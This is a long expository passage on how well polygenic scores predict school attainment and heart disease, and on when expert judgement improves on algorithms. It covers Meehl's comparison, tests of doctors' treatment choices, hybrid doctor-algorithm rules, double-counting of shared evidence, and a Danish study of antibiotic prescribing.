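The first four figures show how much each predictor adds beyond the pupil's age and sex, while the last figure includes age and sex. By the same calculation as before, a pupil one standard deviation above average at 14 has about a 91% chance of being above average at 16.

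Once the researchers took earlier results into account, the genetic scores added almost nothing. One test was how well the scores identified the top tenth of pupils at 16. When one pupil from the top tenth was compared with one from the rest, both chosen at random, earlier exam results ranked the pair correctly between 83% and 95% of the time, depending on the exam, and the genetic scores between 61% and 70%. After the researchers removed everything that earlier results and the school's background data could explain, the genetic scores were right between 51% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Selecting the tenth of pupils with the highest genetic scores would find 24% of the eventual top tenth, while selecting on information available at age 11 would find 51%.

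The likely reason is that earlier results already reflect most of the genes' contribution. If some genetic variants help a child learn to read, the benefit shows up in the reading test at age seven. A teacher reviewing a genetic forecast may therefore treat a low genetic score and a low test mark as two pieces of evidence when they are mostly the same evidence, much as a doctor might count one test result twice.

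The weights in this study date from 2018 and came from research on years of schooling, not exam marks, so a newer score should do somewhat better. It would still leave most of the gap between 13% and 65%. Janssens (2020) points out in *It is time to get real when trying to predict educational performance*, a commentary on the study, that a statistically significant association doesn't guarantee strong prediction. The scores were more useful where no earlier results existed. At age 7, the fuller score added 4.8 percentage points to what the school could explain from facts such as a pupil's sex, special needs and eligibility for free meals.

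In *The practical utility of genetic screening in school settings*, Shero, van Dijk and colleagues (2021) used simulated data to examine both identifying children who will struggle and forecasting every pupil's marks. Many schools already give short progress tests during the year, which correlate with end-of-year results at about 0.4 to 0.7. A genetic score that explained 10% of the variation in results added 1 to 4 percentage points to the variation explained by the tests. A score that explained 2%, roughly the level for reading in the early grades, added less than one point.

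Shero and colleagues are more hopeful about screening for learning disabilities, which they define as finishing in the lowest part of the class. Among 1,000 children, 100 will end the year in the bottom tenth. The paper's percentages imply that a progress test with a middling correlation of 0.55 would flag about 200 children, including 55 of those 100. If the school also flagged every child with a low genetic score, using the score that explains 10%, it would flag about 330, including 69 of the 100.

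Shero and colleagues count that as a benefit because it misses fewer children who need help. But a school could flag 330 children without DNA data, by raising the cut-off on its own test. In the same statistical model, that would find about 73 of the 100. Even an ideal weighting of test and genetic score would find only about 74. If a school instead flagged only children who do badly on both measures, more of its warnings would be right (36% instead of 28%), but it would miss more of the children who need help.

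### Genes, homes and siblings

If some genetic variants helped parents stay in education, their child may inherit those variants and also grow up with more money and books. The child's genetic score then partly reflects the household. Comparing siblings removes much of this household effect, because siblings share parents and inherit their variants at random.

Okbay and colleagues made this kind of comparison with about 53,000 people who had siblings in the data and 3,500 whose parents' DNA was available. After they adjusted for the parents' scores, the association between a person's own score and years of schooling fell to 56% of its original size. They call this remaining association the direct effect. Because explained variation is proportional to the square of the association, the direct effect accounts for only 31% of it, or about 4 or 5 of the 12–16 percentage points. For height, 91%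 of the association remained after the same adjustment.

Later results differ on how much of a genetic score's power to predict school achievement remains after accounting for environmental confounding, meaning influences that run in families alongside the genes. Starr, Ruks and colleagues (2026) studied 8,115 non-identical twins from Britain, the United States, Sweden and Germany in *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries*. Confounding accounted for between 10% and 65% of the score's predictive power, depending on the country and the children's age. They found no consistent pattern by age or type of school system, and describe explanations of the differences as speculative.

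Findings on scores for cognitive ability also conflict. In 2026 a company reported a score that explained 16.4% of the variation in a short reasoning test, and it said that 88% of the association remained in comparisons between siblings. The company keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't check the 16.4%. In British non-identical twins, a score for intelligence predicted differences within pairs only a little over half as strongly as differences between unrelated people. The choice of trait may explain some of the disagreement, since Okbay and colleagues also found that more of the association remained within families for cognitive performance scores (82%) than for schooling scores (56%). But it can't explain the weaker result in twins, because that score was also for intelligence.

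A genomic score that predicts partly through the home can still forecast how a pupil will do, but it is much less useful for telling two siblings apart. It can also mislead a teacher who takes a low score as a fact about the child's own biology, when a good part of it reflects the parents' circumstances.

### The case for using DNA in schools

Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist at King's College London, is the best-known advocate of using polygenic scores in education. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics sets out the argument for using them in *Navigating genomics and education* (2025). DNA doesn't change, so a score is available from birth, years before a child sits any test. It can also distinguish between siblings, which their parents' education cannot. The differences at the extremes are large, with an average IQ of 92 in the group with the lowest scores for intelligence and 108 in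 the group with the highest. Schools could use the scores to find the children most likely to struggle and help them before they fall behind.

The strongest argument for using genetic scores is that they are available early, when a four-year-old has no exam results. But a school can also ask about the parents' education at that age, and Morris and colleagues found that family background predicted results at least as well as the scores did. The scores are also weakest at predicting the specific skills, such as early reading, that a teacher of young children would most like to predict.

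The Nuffield Council's report also raises practical objections. Special-needs support is scarce in England, and if schools accepted genetic evidence, families who could pay for tests would have an advantage in getting that support. A low score might also lower a teacher's expectations and so become self-fulfilling. England once judged schools by a measure that adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, but dropped it over similar concerns that it built in lower expectations for poorer children. The research consortium behind the 3-million-person study has warned that individual results "should be regarded essentially as entertainment".

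*Genomics* (Hooper, Azarbadegan and colleagues, 2024), a report that the Department for Education commissioned from the research company Ipsos, concludes that earlier attainment and teachers' observations will remain far more accurate than genetic scores for predicting a child's attainment. This is one of the few direct endorsements in the debate of what only teachers know about their pupils, although the report does not directly test teachers' predictions against genetic scores. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that teachers know what a pupil responds to, whether something upsetting has happened at home, and how well the pupil is, and that it is unclear what a genome would add.

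Hooper and colleagues see more promise in early screening for particular conditions, especially autism, which doctors mostly diagnose after the age of three. They cite a study in which people with the highest genetic scores were nearly three times as likely to have autism as those with the lowest. If that meant three children in 100 instead of one, 97 of every 100 children with a high score would still not have autism. Hooper and colleagues accept that such scores cannot accurately predict autism in the general population, but expect them to work better among children with a known mutation that already raises their risk.

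### Why a forecast doesn't choose a lesson

Even if a genetic score could perfectly predict that a five-year-old would be a slow reader, it would not help the teacher choose between more phonics, a smaller group and extra reading at home. To tailor teaching, the teacher needs to know how much each option improves reading, and how that effect varies with the score.

A simple model makes the gap clear. Let S be a pupil's score, and let T be 1 if the pupil gets a new way of teaching and 0 otherwise:

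result = a + bS + cT + dST.

The new method changes this pupil's result by c + dS, where S is the pupil's genetic score. A genome-wide association study helps researchers estimate b, which is how strongly the score predicts results. Tailoring depends on d, which is how much more, or less, the method helps pupils with higher scores. If d is zero, the same method is best for every pupil, however large b is. A score with a small b could still be useful if d is large. To estimate d, researchers would have to collect DNA from pupils, randomly assign them to teaching methods, and compare the gains at different scores.

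Unlike genetic scores for schooling, a stroke patient's CYP2C19 result shows the doctor what to consider changing, because the gene changes the effect of a particular drug.

*Ethics, genomics and education* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) reports that the same difference came up at a workshop of 19 experts. Participants noted that there is good evidence that diet and exercise lower the risk of heart disease, but much weaker evidence on how to lower a child's risk of poor maths ability. The Council calls for "extreme caution" before anyone uses scores in schools. Better prediction alone would not remove this objection, because a child with a low score, like the invented pupil Ana, may be at the top of the list for extra help and yet gain little from the kind of help on offer.

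### Moving patients across the line for heart disease

With heart disease, doctors at least have a treatment to offer. In England, they estimate a patient's ten-year risk with QRISK, a formula based on conventional risk factors, and patients above 10% become eligible for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A polygenic score for heart disease can be useful if it moves the right people above that threshold. For example, a high score might raise a patient's estimated risk from 9% to 11%, making them eligible for a statin.

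In a British pilot, researchers added a polygenic risk score to QRISK for 836 people aged 45 to 64 at routine health checks. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, a critical analysis from 2025, reworks the data and finds that 90% would have had the same advice either way. Another 5%, or about 42 people, became eligible for a statin, and 5% stopped being eligible. The critics stress that the total number of eligible people did not change, but the exchange would still be worthwhile if those who became eligible were truly at greater risk than those who stopped being eligible. To find out, researchers would have to follow both groups for years and count heart attacks.

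More patients change risk category when researchers start with those near the threshold. Ratman, Tshiaba and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic risk scores improve CAD risk prediction*, studied people with a conventional ten-year risk of 5–20%, and a combined score moved between 7.0% and 10.7% of them into the high-risk group. EMJ's *Polygenic Risk Score Improves CAD Risk Assessment* (2026) covers early results from 584 moderate-risk patients in Catalonia, of whom 26.5% changed category, more of them down than up. Its headline figure of 42.6% also includes the 16% whose assessment changed but who stayed in the same category. The article is based on a press release from GENinCode, which makes genetic tests, and several members of Ratman's team also work for testing companies.

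The number of patients a score reclassifies shows how much it changes decisions, but is weak evidence of whether those decisions improve. The C-statistic, one measure of accuracy, is the chance that a person who goes on to develop the disease had a higher estimated risk than a person who does not. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, a review from November 2026, reports that adding a polygenic score raised the C-statistic from 0.76 to 0.78 in one large population.

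Another measure, net reclassification improvement, starts with the people who later fell ill and subtracts the share who moved down from the share who moved up. It does the reverse for those who stayed well and adds the two results. The improvement was 4.0% in the same population, but two American cohorts showed no significant gain. The British company Genomics (2025) reports 6% for its own score when added to PREVENT, a newer American risk formula. An improvement of 4% could mean that of every 100 people who later became ill, four more moved up than moved down, with no net change among the rest. That may be useful to a health service with millions of patients, but a doctor will rarely notice the difference when treating one patient.

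Medicine has some evidence, which education lacks, on whether genetic scores predict who benefits most from an intervention. In analyses of statin trials cited by the review, people with the highest genetic risk gained most from the drug, in both relative and absolute terms. A high score may therefore be a reason to treat someone as well as a sign of danger. Evidence from trials in which doctors acted on the scores is limited so far.

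*Polygenic scores and public health services* (Babb de Villiers, Mills and Wilson, 2026) reports that two scores for the same disease can be about equally accurate across a population and still disagree about a particular patient, with one rating the person high-risk and the other moderate. A doctor reviewing the scores has no obvious way to tell which is right, and won't know they disagree if the laboratory reports only one. The same report notes that giving statins and low-dose blood-pressure drugs to all eligible adults over 50 could prevent 60–70% of heart attacks and strokes without genetic testing, if everyone took the pills. Few populations take them that consistently, but a more selective approach would still find that result hard to beat.

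Polygenic risk scores are coming into medical use before there is agreement on their value. *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease*, a review from May 2026, says that the scores' usefulness in routine practice has yet to be established. But the American hospital group Mass General Brigham already offers clinicians across the country a test for eight heart and circulatory conditions, and the English health service plans to introduce polygenic scores as part of a new genomics service by 2035.

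### Weaker forecasts outside European ancestry

Most of these figures apply to people of European ancestry, because most of the DNA came from them. By one count, they made up over 94% of participants in genome-wide studies but about 16% of the world's population. Morris and colleagues excluded children of non-European ancestry, and Okbay and colleagues built their score using only data from people of European ancestry.

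When Okbay and colleagues tested their score on Americans of African ancestry, it explained 1.3% of the variation in schooling in one sample and 2.3% in the other, instead of 12% and 16%. If a score explains 2% of the variation, a pupil one standard deviation above average on it has a 56% chance of being above average in schooling, compared with 67% in the earlier example. Scores for other traits lose less accuracy, but in two earlier analyses they kept on average only 22% and 36% of it.

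Genetic scores lose accuracy in other populations partly for technical reasons. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does, and these links differ between populations. Some variants are also common in one population and rare in another. Okbay and colleagues found that these two factors could not fully explain the loss of accuracy in predicting schooling. Differences in environment, and in how genes and environment are correlated, probably contribute.

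Heart-disease scores have the same weakness. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* describes polygenic scores as several times more accurate in people of European ancestry. Researchers can reduce the gap by training on more varied data. Ratman and colleagues combined scores from several ancestries and reported significant improvements over the conventional formula for Hispanic and South Asian patients.

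Single-gene tests work better across ancestries than polygenic scores do, since a non-working CYP2C19 enzyme fails to activate clopidogrel in anyone. But a laboratory that checks only for the variants common in Europeans can miss a rarer one and report a normal result. A doctor reading that report, or a polygenic score printed without the ancestry of the people whose data produced it, sees a result that looks equally precise for every patient.

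## The theory of when expert judgement improves on an algorithm

A doctor who knows that researchers built a polygenic score from the DNA of people unlike the patient has good reason to give the score less weight. Such private information improves the result only if it changes which treatment is best for that patient and the expert gives it the right weight. Statisticians and economists have worked out how hard those conditions are to meet and how a hospital could check them.

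### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether trained clinicians or simple formulas better predict what people will do. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out the terms of the comparison. There are only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. The clinician and the formula have the same information about each person, and the better predictor is the one with the higher average accuracy over many cases.

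The earliest study Meehl found was a 1928 report on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess checked each prisoner for 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, gave one point for each, and predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. He was right about 86% of the men he expected to keep to their parole and 51% of those he expected to violate it. One prison psychiatrist was right about 85% and 30%, and another about 80% and 51%, although both could answer "uncertain" in difficult cases.

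Formulas also did better than clinicians in later reviews. Recht cites a review from 2000 in which Grove and colleagues examined 136 comparisons of the two. Formulas were better by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them and clinicians in fewer than 6%, with little difference in the rest. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, formulas did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from the terms of the comparison. If 70 of 100 prisoners with identical records will complete their parole, a formula that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. A clinician with only the same records has no basis for telling the prisoners apart. If the clinician picks out 20 as likely failures, about 14 of those will succeed, and the clinician will be right about 62 times overall.

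Real clinicians often know things that aren't in the record. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula based on his habits predicts that he will go this Friday. A clinician who sees that he has broken his leg will predict that he won't. The broken leg is decisive, but it is too rare an event to be included in the formula.

The standard reply is that experts find too many exceptions like the broken leg. Suppose the formula is right on 90 of 100 Fridays, and a clinician who overrides it only for the broken leg is right on 91. If the clinician also overrides it on five other Fridays because the professor looks tired or has a deadline, and these things make no difference to him, he will still go to the cinema on four or five of those Fridays, and the clinician's score will fall to about 87. Meehl's answer was to count how often a clinician's predictions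 come true, which other people can do however the clinician arrives at them.

If both kinds of mistake matter equally, overriding a yes-or-no prediction helps only when the expert is right in more than half of the overrides. In medicine, one mistake is often worse than the other. A doctor who withholds a drug because of a suspected severe allergy may be right to do so even if such suspicions are wrong nine times out of ten, provided there is an equally good alternative. How well the expert understands the exception also matters. The patient who buys omeprazole over the counter is close to a true broken leg, because doctors know how omeprazole interferes with clopidogrel. A vague feeling that clopidogrel won't suit her is a weaker reason to override, closer to the professor's tired face.

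### Testing whether doctors choose the right patients

Doctors choosing a treatment also have to judge its effect. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, show how to test doctors' choices by combining a randomised trial with records of ordinary practice. The trial supplies two averages: V_T, the average outcome if everyone gets the treatment, and V_C, the average if nobody does. The records supply V_U, the average under usual care, where doctors decide, and p, the share of patients they treat. Outcomes run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The first step is to calculate

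G = V_U − [pV_T + (1 − p)V_C].

The expression in square brackets is what doctors would achieve by treating the same share of patients at random. G is therefore positive when doctors tend to pick patients who benefit more than average.

Suppose that, out of 100 patients, 50 recover if nobody gets the treatment and 75 if everybody does, so V_C is 0.50 and V_T is 0.75. Doctors treat ten of the 100 and 55 recover, so V_U is 0.55 and p is 0.1. Treating ten at random would give a recovery rate of 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.525, so G is 0.55 − 0.525 = +0.025. The doctors know something about who benefits, but 20 fewer patients recover than if they had treated everyone.

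An average can hide some excellent doctors. Shahn and Stensrud calculate the largest possible share of encounters with doctors who do at least as well as treating everyone:

(V_U − V_C) / (V_T − V_C).

Here, at most 0.05/0.25, or 20%, of encounters could have been with doctors who achieved 0.75. If the other 80% were with doctors who achieved 0.50, the average would be exactly 0.55, and a larger share of excellent doctors would push it higher. The true share could also be zero, since the data fit just as well if every doctor achieves 0.55.

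A patient can use the same reasoning to decide how much to trust a doctor. Suppose the good doctors raise the chance of recovery by 5 percentage points compared with treating everyone, in which case at most 17% of encounters can be with them. Suppose also that all the other doctors do no better than treating nobody, so they lower the chance of recovery by 25 points compared with treating everyone. The patient should then prefer the doctor's judgement to treating everyone only if more than 83% sure that this doctor is one of the good ones.

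These calculations rest on three assumptions. The trial and the records must describe the same kind of patient. Doctors who treat more readily must not also see patients who benefit more, as might happen if those patients go to academic hospitals where the doctors trained more recently. And no doctor's results may be worse than if nobody were treated. Shahn and Stensrud call the last assumption charitable, but it lowers the maximum share of encounters that could be with the best doctors. If the worst doctors achieved only 0.40, up to 43% of encounters could be with doctors who match treating everyone, because the bad results would offset more good ones.

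The bound applies when usual care falls between the two trial results. If usual care does better than both, patients are better off on average following their doctors than taking the option that did better in the trial. If it does worse than both, the doctors are treating the wrong patients. The test also ignores how sure a doctor is. A doctor with a poor overall record may still be right about the one patient with an obvious broken leg. The test also covers only one decision at one time, although much of a doctor's skill may lie in knowing when to treat.

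"Treat everyone" is about the simplest algorithm possible. A tailored algorithm varies its advice according to the patient's record, so patients with identical records get the same advice. A hospital with enough data could therefore run the test separately within each group of identical patient records, and researchers have run related tests on hospital data.

### Using the doctor's intention as data

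If doctors' choices contain useful information, an algorithm can use it. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, propose asking the doctor, before the software recommends anything, whether they would send the patient to intensive care if it were up to them. The algorithm adds the answer to the patient's record of age and test results, then picks the treatment with the best average outcome among patients with the same record and answer. Statisticians call a treatment rule a regime, and they call this kind "superoptimal" because it can beat the best rule based on the record alone.

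A hospital can estimate the effects it needs from the same four numbers as before. In the example, usual care differs from treating nobody only for the ten patients whom doctors treat. Treating those ten adds five recoveries, so their average effect is 0.5. Treating all 100 patients adds 25 recoveries compared with treating nobody, so the other 90 must account for 20 of them, an average effect of about 0.22. The doctors picked patients who benefit more on average, but the treatment also helps the others on average, so the best rule is still to treat everyone, whatever the doctor answers.

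The answer matters when the treatment helps the patients a doctor would treat and harms the rest. Suppose the hospital also has 100 older patients, of whom 50 recover if nobody gets the treatment and 55 if everybody does. When doctors decide whom to treat, they treat 40, and 60 of the 100 recover. Treating those 40 therefore adds ten recoveries, an average effect of 0.25. Since treating everyone adds only five, treating the other 60 must reduce recoveries by five, an average effect of about −0.08. For older patients, the best rule is to do what the doctor intends.

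Across both groups, an algorithm that knows only the patients' ages would treat everyone, because the average effect is positive in each group, and 130 of the 200 would recover. The doctors on their own would achieve 115. A rule that treats all the younger patients and follows the doctor for the older ones would achieve 135, which is synergy. There are three possible instructions for any group of patients with the same record:

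| Effect where the doctor would treat | Effect where the doctor would not | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive, or both negative | Both positive, or both negative | Follow the algorithm |
| Positive | Negative | Follow the doctor |
| Negative | Positive | Do the opposite of what the doctor intends |

The instruction to do the opposite could expose a serious mistake in ordinary practice, even though it sounds absurd. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century Hungarian physician. In their account, women whom doctors expected to have difficult births went to prestigious teaching hospitals, where they died more often of childbed fever because physicians came from autopsies with unwashed hands. Data of this kind would have supported sending those women elsewhere, though the lasting remedy was for doctors to wash their hands.

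A superoptimal rule can't do worse on average than the doctors or the ordinary algorithm, because the rules it is chosen from include "always follow the doctor" and "always follow the algorithm". This guarantee requires reliable estimates of the average outcome under each treatment, and doctors whose stated intentions match what they would have done. With too few patients, the estimated rule may differ from the true best one and do worse than either the doctors or the ordinary algorithm. *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2025) extends the approach to cases where researchers can't determine an effect exactly but can set limits on it.

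The guarantee also applies only when the rule is followed, so it no longer holds once a doctor sees the recommendation and overrides it. As a compromise, the software could show two recommendations, one for a doctor inclined to treat and one for a doctor who isn't. The doctor could then check their own plan without having to declare it.

Developers who train an algorithm on past records often assume that the records contain every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. If so, the doctor's intended treatment adds no useful information, and the best rule based on the records does at least as well as the doctors. If doctors act on useful information missing from the records, the assumption is false and the algorithm's estimates may be wrong. A hospital therefore can't rely on this assumption to defend its software while also defending its doctors' overrides on the grounds that they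 have such information. Training the algorithm on a randomised trial avoids the assumption, but then the algorithm isn't guaranteed to do better than the doctors.

### Letting the doctor go first

Asking for the doctor's intention works only if the doctor has formed one. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that doctors have little reason to think a case through if software will make the decision anyway, and that their answers may become less reliable after the software has repeatedly overruled them. Doctors may also change their answers once they know how the software uses them. A doctor who wants an intensive-care bed for a patient, and has learned that the software does the opposite of what doctors say in such cases, can say that they would not admit the patient. The software would then rely on answers that no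 longer have the same meaning as those in the original data.

For treatments that involve a series of decisions, the proposed solution is an "initiation regime". The doctor treats the patient as usual until the algorithm is expected to do better, and the algorithm then makes all the later decisions. The doctor's early choices take effect, so the doctor has good reason to think about them, and the algorithm can use them as clues to what the doctor noticed. The switch can come at different times for different patients. The best initiation regime can't do worse on average than ordinary care or the algorithm alone, because never switching is the same as the first and switching at the start is the same as the second. A rule that kept asking what the doctor intended to do after the switch might do better still, but doctors would again have no reason to form an intention.

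Having doctors decide first and an algorithm later makes sense if what only the doctor knows is most valuable early on, when the doctor can see that a patient is frail or reluctant and the database contains little. Later the record fills up with test results, side effects and responses to treatment. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial by Poller and colleagues, which compared doses of anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) chosen by doctors with doses chosen by a computer program. For 79% of the patients in the program's group, doctors chose the dose during the first three weeks. Clotting in the program's group stayed closer to the target than in patients with standard care. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the program would have done as well from the first day.

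A school could try something similar. A tutoring program like Lynnette starts every pupil with the same estimate for a new skill, so a teacher could choose a new pupil's first exercises and let the program take over once it had a log to work from. With clopidogrel, though, the doctor's information may matter more later in treatment. The genetic result can be on file from the first day, while the doctor learns about bruising and missed doses over the following months. An initiation regime never returns control to the doctor, so it would not use what the doctor learned after the switch.

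Direct comparisons of an initiation regime with its alternatives come from simulation. Laurendeau and colleagues simulated patients with chronic back pain who received either the antidepressant duloxetine or support with self-care, and three months later either exercise with manual therapy or a form of psychotherapy. On a scale where higher is better, patients averaged 9.80 under doctors' decisions, 9.88 under the algorithm and 10.10 under the initiation regime. When the researchers changed how unrecorded information affected the treatments' results, the averages were 8.64, 10.55 and 11.23, respectively. The real pain scale stops at 10, so these figures are useful for ranking the three approaches but not for predicting patients' pain.

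Researchers can find the best switching point for a single decision about real patients with an ordinary trial and records of usual care, but for a series of decisions they would need a trial in which patients leave usual care and enter the randomised part at different times. With two successive choices between two treatments, this trial would have seven arms instead of four. Some trials already recruit patients in a similar way, by following a large group in ordinary care and randomly offering some of them a new treatment.

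### Advice that doctors follow only in part

Theories of the best rule usually assume that people follow it in full. Suppose a patient's treatment involves two decisions, and 70% of patients recover under current practice. An algorithm recommends changing both decisions, which would raise recovery to 85%. Changing only one would lower it to 50%, perhaps because the second drug controls the side effects of the first. If doctors accept each recommendation half the time, independently and at random, a quarter of patients get the full plan, a quarter get current practice and half get only one of the changes. About 64% recover, fewer than if either the algorithm or the doctors decided alone.

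Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show that even rare departures from a plan can do severe damage of this kind. They propose that designers allow for how often people will follow the advice. In the example, suppose that a modest change to the first decision raised recovery to 75% without a second step. If doctors accepted this change half the time, 72.5% of patients would recover, so it would be better advice than the ambitious plan.

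The effect of an override depends largely on why the doctor departs from the plan. A doctor who refuses the second drug because the patient is allergic to it isn't refusing at random. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give examples in which the mixture does better than either policy alone. Still, a hospital that lets doctors override single steps should check what happens to patients who get only part of a plan.

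### Counting the same evidence twice

An expert with useful private information can still lose its benefit through correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. The doctor who counted one test result twice made this mistake.

Amin and colleagues describe a case in which agreement between doctor and AI is strong evidence. A disease affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%, provided that they used different evidence. If both rely on the same X-ray and always agree, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treated the flags as independent might start treating patients for a disease that about 14 in 15 of them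 don't have.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's evidence that the expert already has. In their model, an expert and an AI each estimate some quantity, such as the right dose for a patient. Let the expert's evidence and general background knowledge each have a strength of 1, and let the AI's evidence have a strength of a. The average squared error is 1/2 for the expert alone and 1/(1 + a) for the AI alone. For an expert who uses the AI's estimate but ignores the overlap, it is

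1/T + 2λa/T², where T = 2 + a.

The second term is the cost of the overlap. With λ at 0.6, the model gives these errors, where lower is better:

| Strength of the AI's evidence | Expert alone | AI alone | Expert with AI, ignoring overlap | Expert with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

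An expert who ignores the overlap does slightly worse with the weak AI than alone. When the AI is as strong as this expert, the two together do better than either alone, but a still stronger AI does better without the expert. An expert who allowed for the overlap would gain from all three AIs and would improve slightly on even the strongest.

More generally, advice from even a weak AI helps when the expert already knows less than half of the AI's evidence. Above half, the advice does harm until the AI is strong enough to make up for the expert counting the shared evidence twice. In this example, synergy becomes impossible once the overlap passes 75%. The model also implies that a good enough AI will do better alone than with the expert, but this is because it assumes that experts never learn to discount what they already know. Experiments that compare experts alone, the AI alone and the two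 together can measure how far real experts fail to discount it.

Making the AI more accurate doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If a newer version uses the same records as the old one, the expert will already know roughly the same share of its evidence. Amin and colleagues suggest training the AI to predict what experts miss. Designers could also show the evidence behind each recommendation. If a teacher could see that a tutoring program had flagged a pupil because of the same three wrong answers the teacher had just read, the teacher would know not to treat the flag as a second opinion.

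## Records of real decisions in which experts could depart from the algorithm

Researchers can work out in theory when a doctor or teacher would improve on an algorithm, but they need data to find out how often this happens. Prescription registers, hospital files and tutoring logs hold millions of decisions made under time pressure about patients or pupils in front of the professional. For some of these decisions, the professional saw an algorithm's advice and could override it. For others, researchers later ran an algorithm on the same cases and compared its answers with what the professional had done.

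### The outcome nobody sees

A record can make overrides look better or worse than they were because it never shows how a patient would have done under the other option. Suppose an alert advises doctors to switch 200 patients from clopidogrel to another drug. The doctors switch 100 of them, and eight have another stroke. They override the alert for the other 100, and five have another stroke. The overrides could have caused harm even though fewer strokes followed them. The doctors may have overridden the alert for their healthier patients, and the record cannot rule out that only three of those patients would have had another stroke on the other drug.

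Researchers can avoid the problem by studying decisions where a later test shows the right answer, whatever the doctor did. They can also take the missing effects from a randomised trial, as the G test does for a whole group of patients.

### Antibiotics in Danish general practice

Someone with pain on passing urine may have a bacterial infection, which an antibiotic can cure, or one of several conditions it can't. A general practitioner can send a urine sample to a hospital laboratory, but the result takes about three days, so the doctor has to choose between prescribing at once and waiting. Unneeded antibiotics help bacteria become resistant, while waiting leaves an infected patient ill for longer.

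In *Battling Antibiotic Resistance*, Ribers and Ullrich (2019) used this delay to check doctors' decisions. The laboratory result shows whether a patient had bacteria, regardless of whether the doctor prescribed. A later version of their paper, *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, leaves out pregnant women, uses a different algorithm and covers 48,406 visits in 2011 and 2012.

The researchers linked laboratory results from two hospitals in the Copenhagen region to Denmark's national registers, using the identification number that every resident has. They trained the algorithm on data from earlier months to estimate the probability that the laboratory would find bacteria. For each visit, it used only information from before that day, such as the patient's age, sex, occupation, earlier prescriptions and past test results. Pharmacy records showed whether the patient had bought an antibiotic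 on the day of the visit or the day after, before the doctor could know the result. Each visit therefore had a prediction, a treatment decision and a laboratory result to check both against. The doctors never saw the predictions, so the study measures what they knew rather than how well they would review an algorithm's advice.

Doctors prescribed antibiotics at about the right overall rate, but often to the wrong patients. Over the three years from 2010, 38% of patients had a bacterial infection and 39% got an antibiotic immediately. But 39% of the infected patients had to wait for one, and 26% of the uninfected patients got one they didn't need.

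Ribers and Ullrich then looked for a rule that would use fewer antibiotics while treating the same number of infected patients at the first visit. The table compares what doctors did with the best rule of each kind. In every row, about 11,400 infected patients get an antibiotic at that visit.

| Who decides | Antibiotic prescriptions | Prescriptions to uninfected patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as it happened | 18,872 | 7,470 |
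| The algorithm alone | about 20,200 (up 7.1%) | about 8,800 (up 17.9%) |
| The algorithm at high and low risk, doctors in between | about 17,300 (down 8.1%) | about 6,000 (down 20.3%) |

To treat as many infected patients as the doctors did, the algorithm alone had to prescribe to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 40.5%, and that group included too many uninfected people. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because a lower one treats more infections but uses even more antibiotics, while a higher one saves antibiotics but leaves more infected patients waiting. The 2019 version reached the same conclusion with its own algorithm, finding only one month out of 24 in which any cut-off would have let the algorithm match the doctors.

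The shared rule delays treatment when the predicted risk is 32% or less, prescribes when it is at least 60.1%, and leaves the remaining 53% of patients to their doctors. It works because doctors and the algorithm are good at different cases. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those whom doctors treated had bacteria more often than those they didn't treat, and the gap was widest in the middle of the range. The registers are least informative about these patients, but the doctor can ask about the pain or dip a test strip into the urine. Doctors used a strip at 72% of visits. They treated 65% of infected patients when they used one and 48% when they didn't. The strips also give false positives, and doctors who used them prescribed more often to uninfected patients.

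When the predicted risk was very low or very high, the doctors' judgement added too little. Only 27 of the 100 treated patients with the lowest predicted risk had bacteria, while 81 of the 100 untreated patients with the highest predicted risk did. The shared rule would have reversed 15% of all the doctors' decisions.

These savings come from a simulation, which assumes that doctors would follow the rule and otherwise work as before. They might examine patients less carefully once an algorithm made half the decisions, or they might try to keep control of a case by not sending a sample to the laboratory. In a 2026 survey experiment, about a third of Danish doctors ignored an AI tool of this kind. The simulation study also covers only visits at which the doctor sent a sample, about 15% of first visits for a suspected urinary infection according to the 2019 version of the paper.

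The rule would also give immediate treatment to 1,820 infected patients whom doctors had left waiting, and make the same number of other infected patients wait instead. Some of the patients made to wait would need an antibiotic later. If all of them did, the saving in antibiotics would shrink from 8.1% to 5.3%. Women would get more of the immediate treatment and men less. When the researchers divided patients into groups and required the rule to treat as many infected patients in each group as before, the saving was between 6.1% and 8.1%, depending on the grouping.

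The researchers chose the two cut-offs with hindsight, which a health service couldn't do. In the 2019 version, cut-offs chosen with hindsight gave a saving of 9.6%, compared with 7.4% for cut-offs fixed in advance. The later version came close to its main result with cut-offs that the researchers updated at least every six months.

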